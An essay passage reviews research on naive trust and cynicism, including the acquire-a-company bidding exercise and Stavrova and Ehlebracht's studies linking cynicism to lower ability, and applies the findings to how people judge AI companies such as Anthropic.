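People can also be too trusting, and *Naiveté and cynicism in negotiations and other competitive contexts* (2011) reviews research on both mistakes. In a classic exercise by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman, you bid for a company whose current value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100 million. The company would be worth 50 per cent more under your management. The owner knows its current value and will accept any bid that matches or exceeds it. Most people bid between $50 million and $75 million.

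But the owner accepts a bid of $60 million only if the company is worth $60 million or less, so the companies you buy at that price are worth $30 million on average. Under your management they would be worth $45 million, so you lose $15 million on average. Every other bid above zero also loses money on average. People bid anyway because they forget to ask why the owner would say yes. Ignoring interests can do as much harm as exaggerating them, as with sponsored drug trials. A legislator could make a similar mistake with AI by accepting a company's proposed safety standard without asking whether the company already meets it.

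People often think cynics are clever. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019), in *The cynical genius illusion*, described a cynical and an idealistic person to 195 Americans and asked which would do better at various tasks. On average, participants chose the cynic for 70 per cent of the intellectual tasks, such as solving a maths problem, but for only 6 per cent of the social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. When the researchers replaced "idealistic" with "positive" in a second study, the figure for intellectual tasks fell to 56 per cent, so part of the first result may have come from the word "idealistic" suggesting naivety.

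Stavrova and Ehlebracht then checked whether cynics are more able, using surveys of about 200,000 people in 30 countries. More cynical people had, on average, less education and lower scores in reading and arithmetic. The correlation was −0.19 for education and −0.16 for each test, so cynicism and reading scores shared less than 3 per cent of their variation. In a separate German study, teenagers who did better on a reasoning test were slightly less cynical up to seven years later.

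Dismissing Anthropic's critics on these grounds would be a mistake. The link is weak, and the survey used statements about people in general, such as "There are only a few people you can trust completely". A very able journalist may trust her neighbours but distrust AI companies. Stavrova and Ehlebracht also don't know whether ability makes people less cynical or cynics learn less because they distrust what others tell them.

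*Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2023) calls it a paradox that so many people are cynical even though cynicism is linked to numerous bad outcomes. One explanation Stavrova and Ehlebracht mention is that cynics rarely discover their mistakes. If you lend a colleague money and he doesn't repay you, you learn that you trusted him too much, but if you refuse, you never find out that he would have paid you back.

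The link between cynicism and low ability was weaker in countries with more corruption and less respect for the law. The correlation between cynicism and reading skill was −0.29 in Denmark, which had the highest score for clean government, and −0.07 in Russia, which had the lowest. People with high ability scores were much more cynical in corrupt countries than in honest ones, whereas people with the very lowest ability scores were about equally cynical everywhere. Hanson's impression that people who know an institution well tend to be more cynical about it may be right where the institution deserves cynicism. Newport's conversations with people connected to Anthropic and OpenAI made him less cynical, at least about whether they believed their own warnings.
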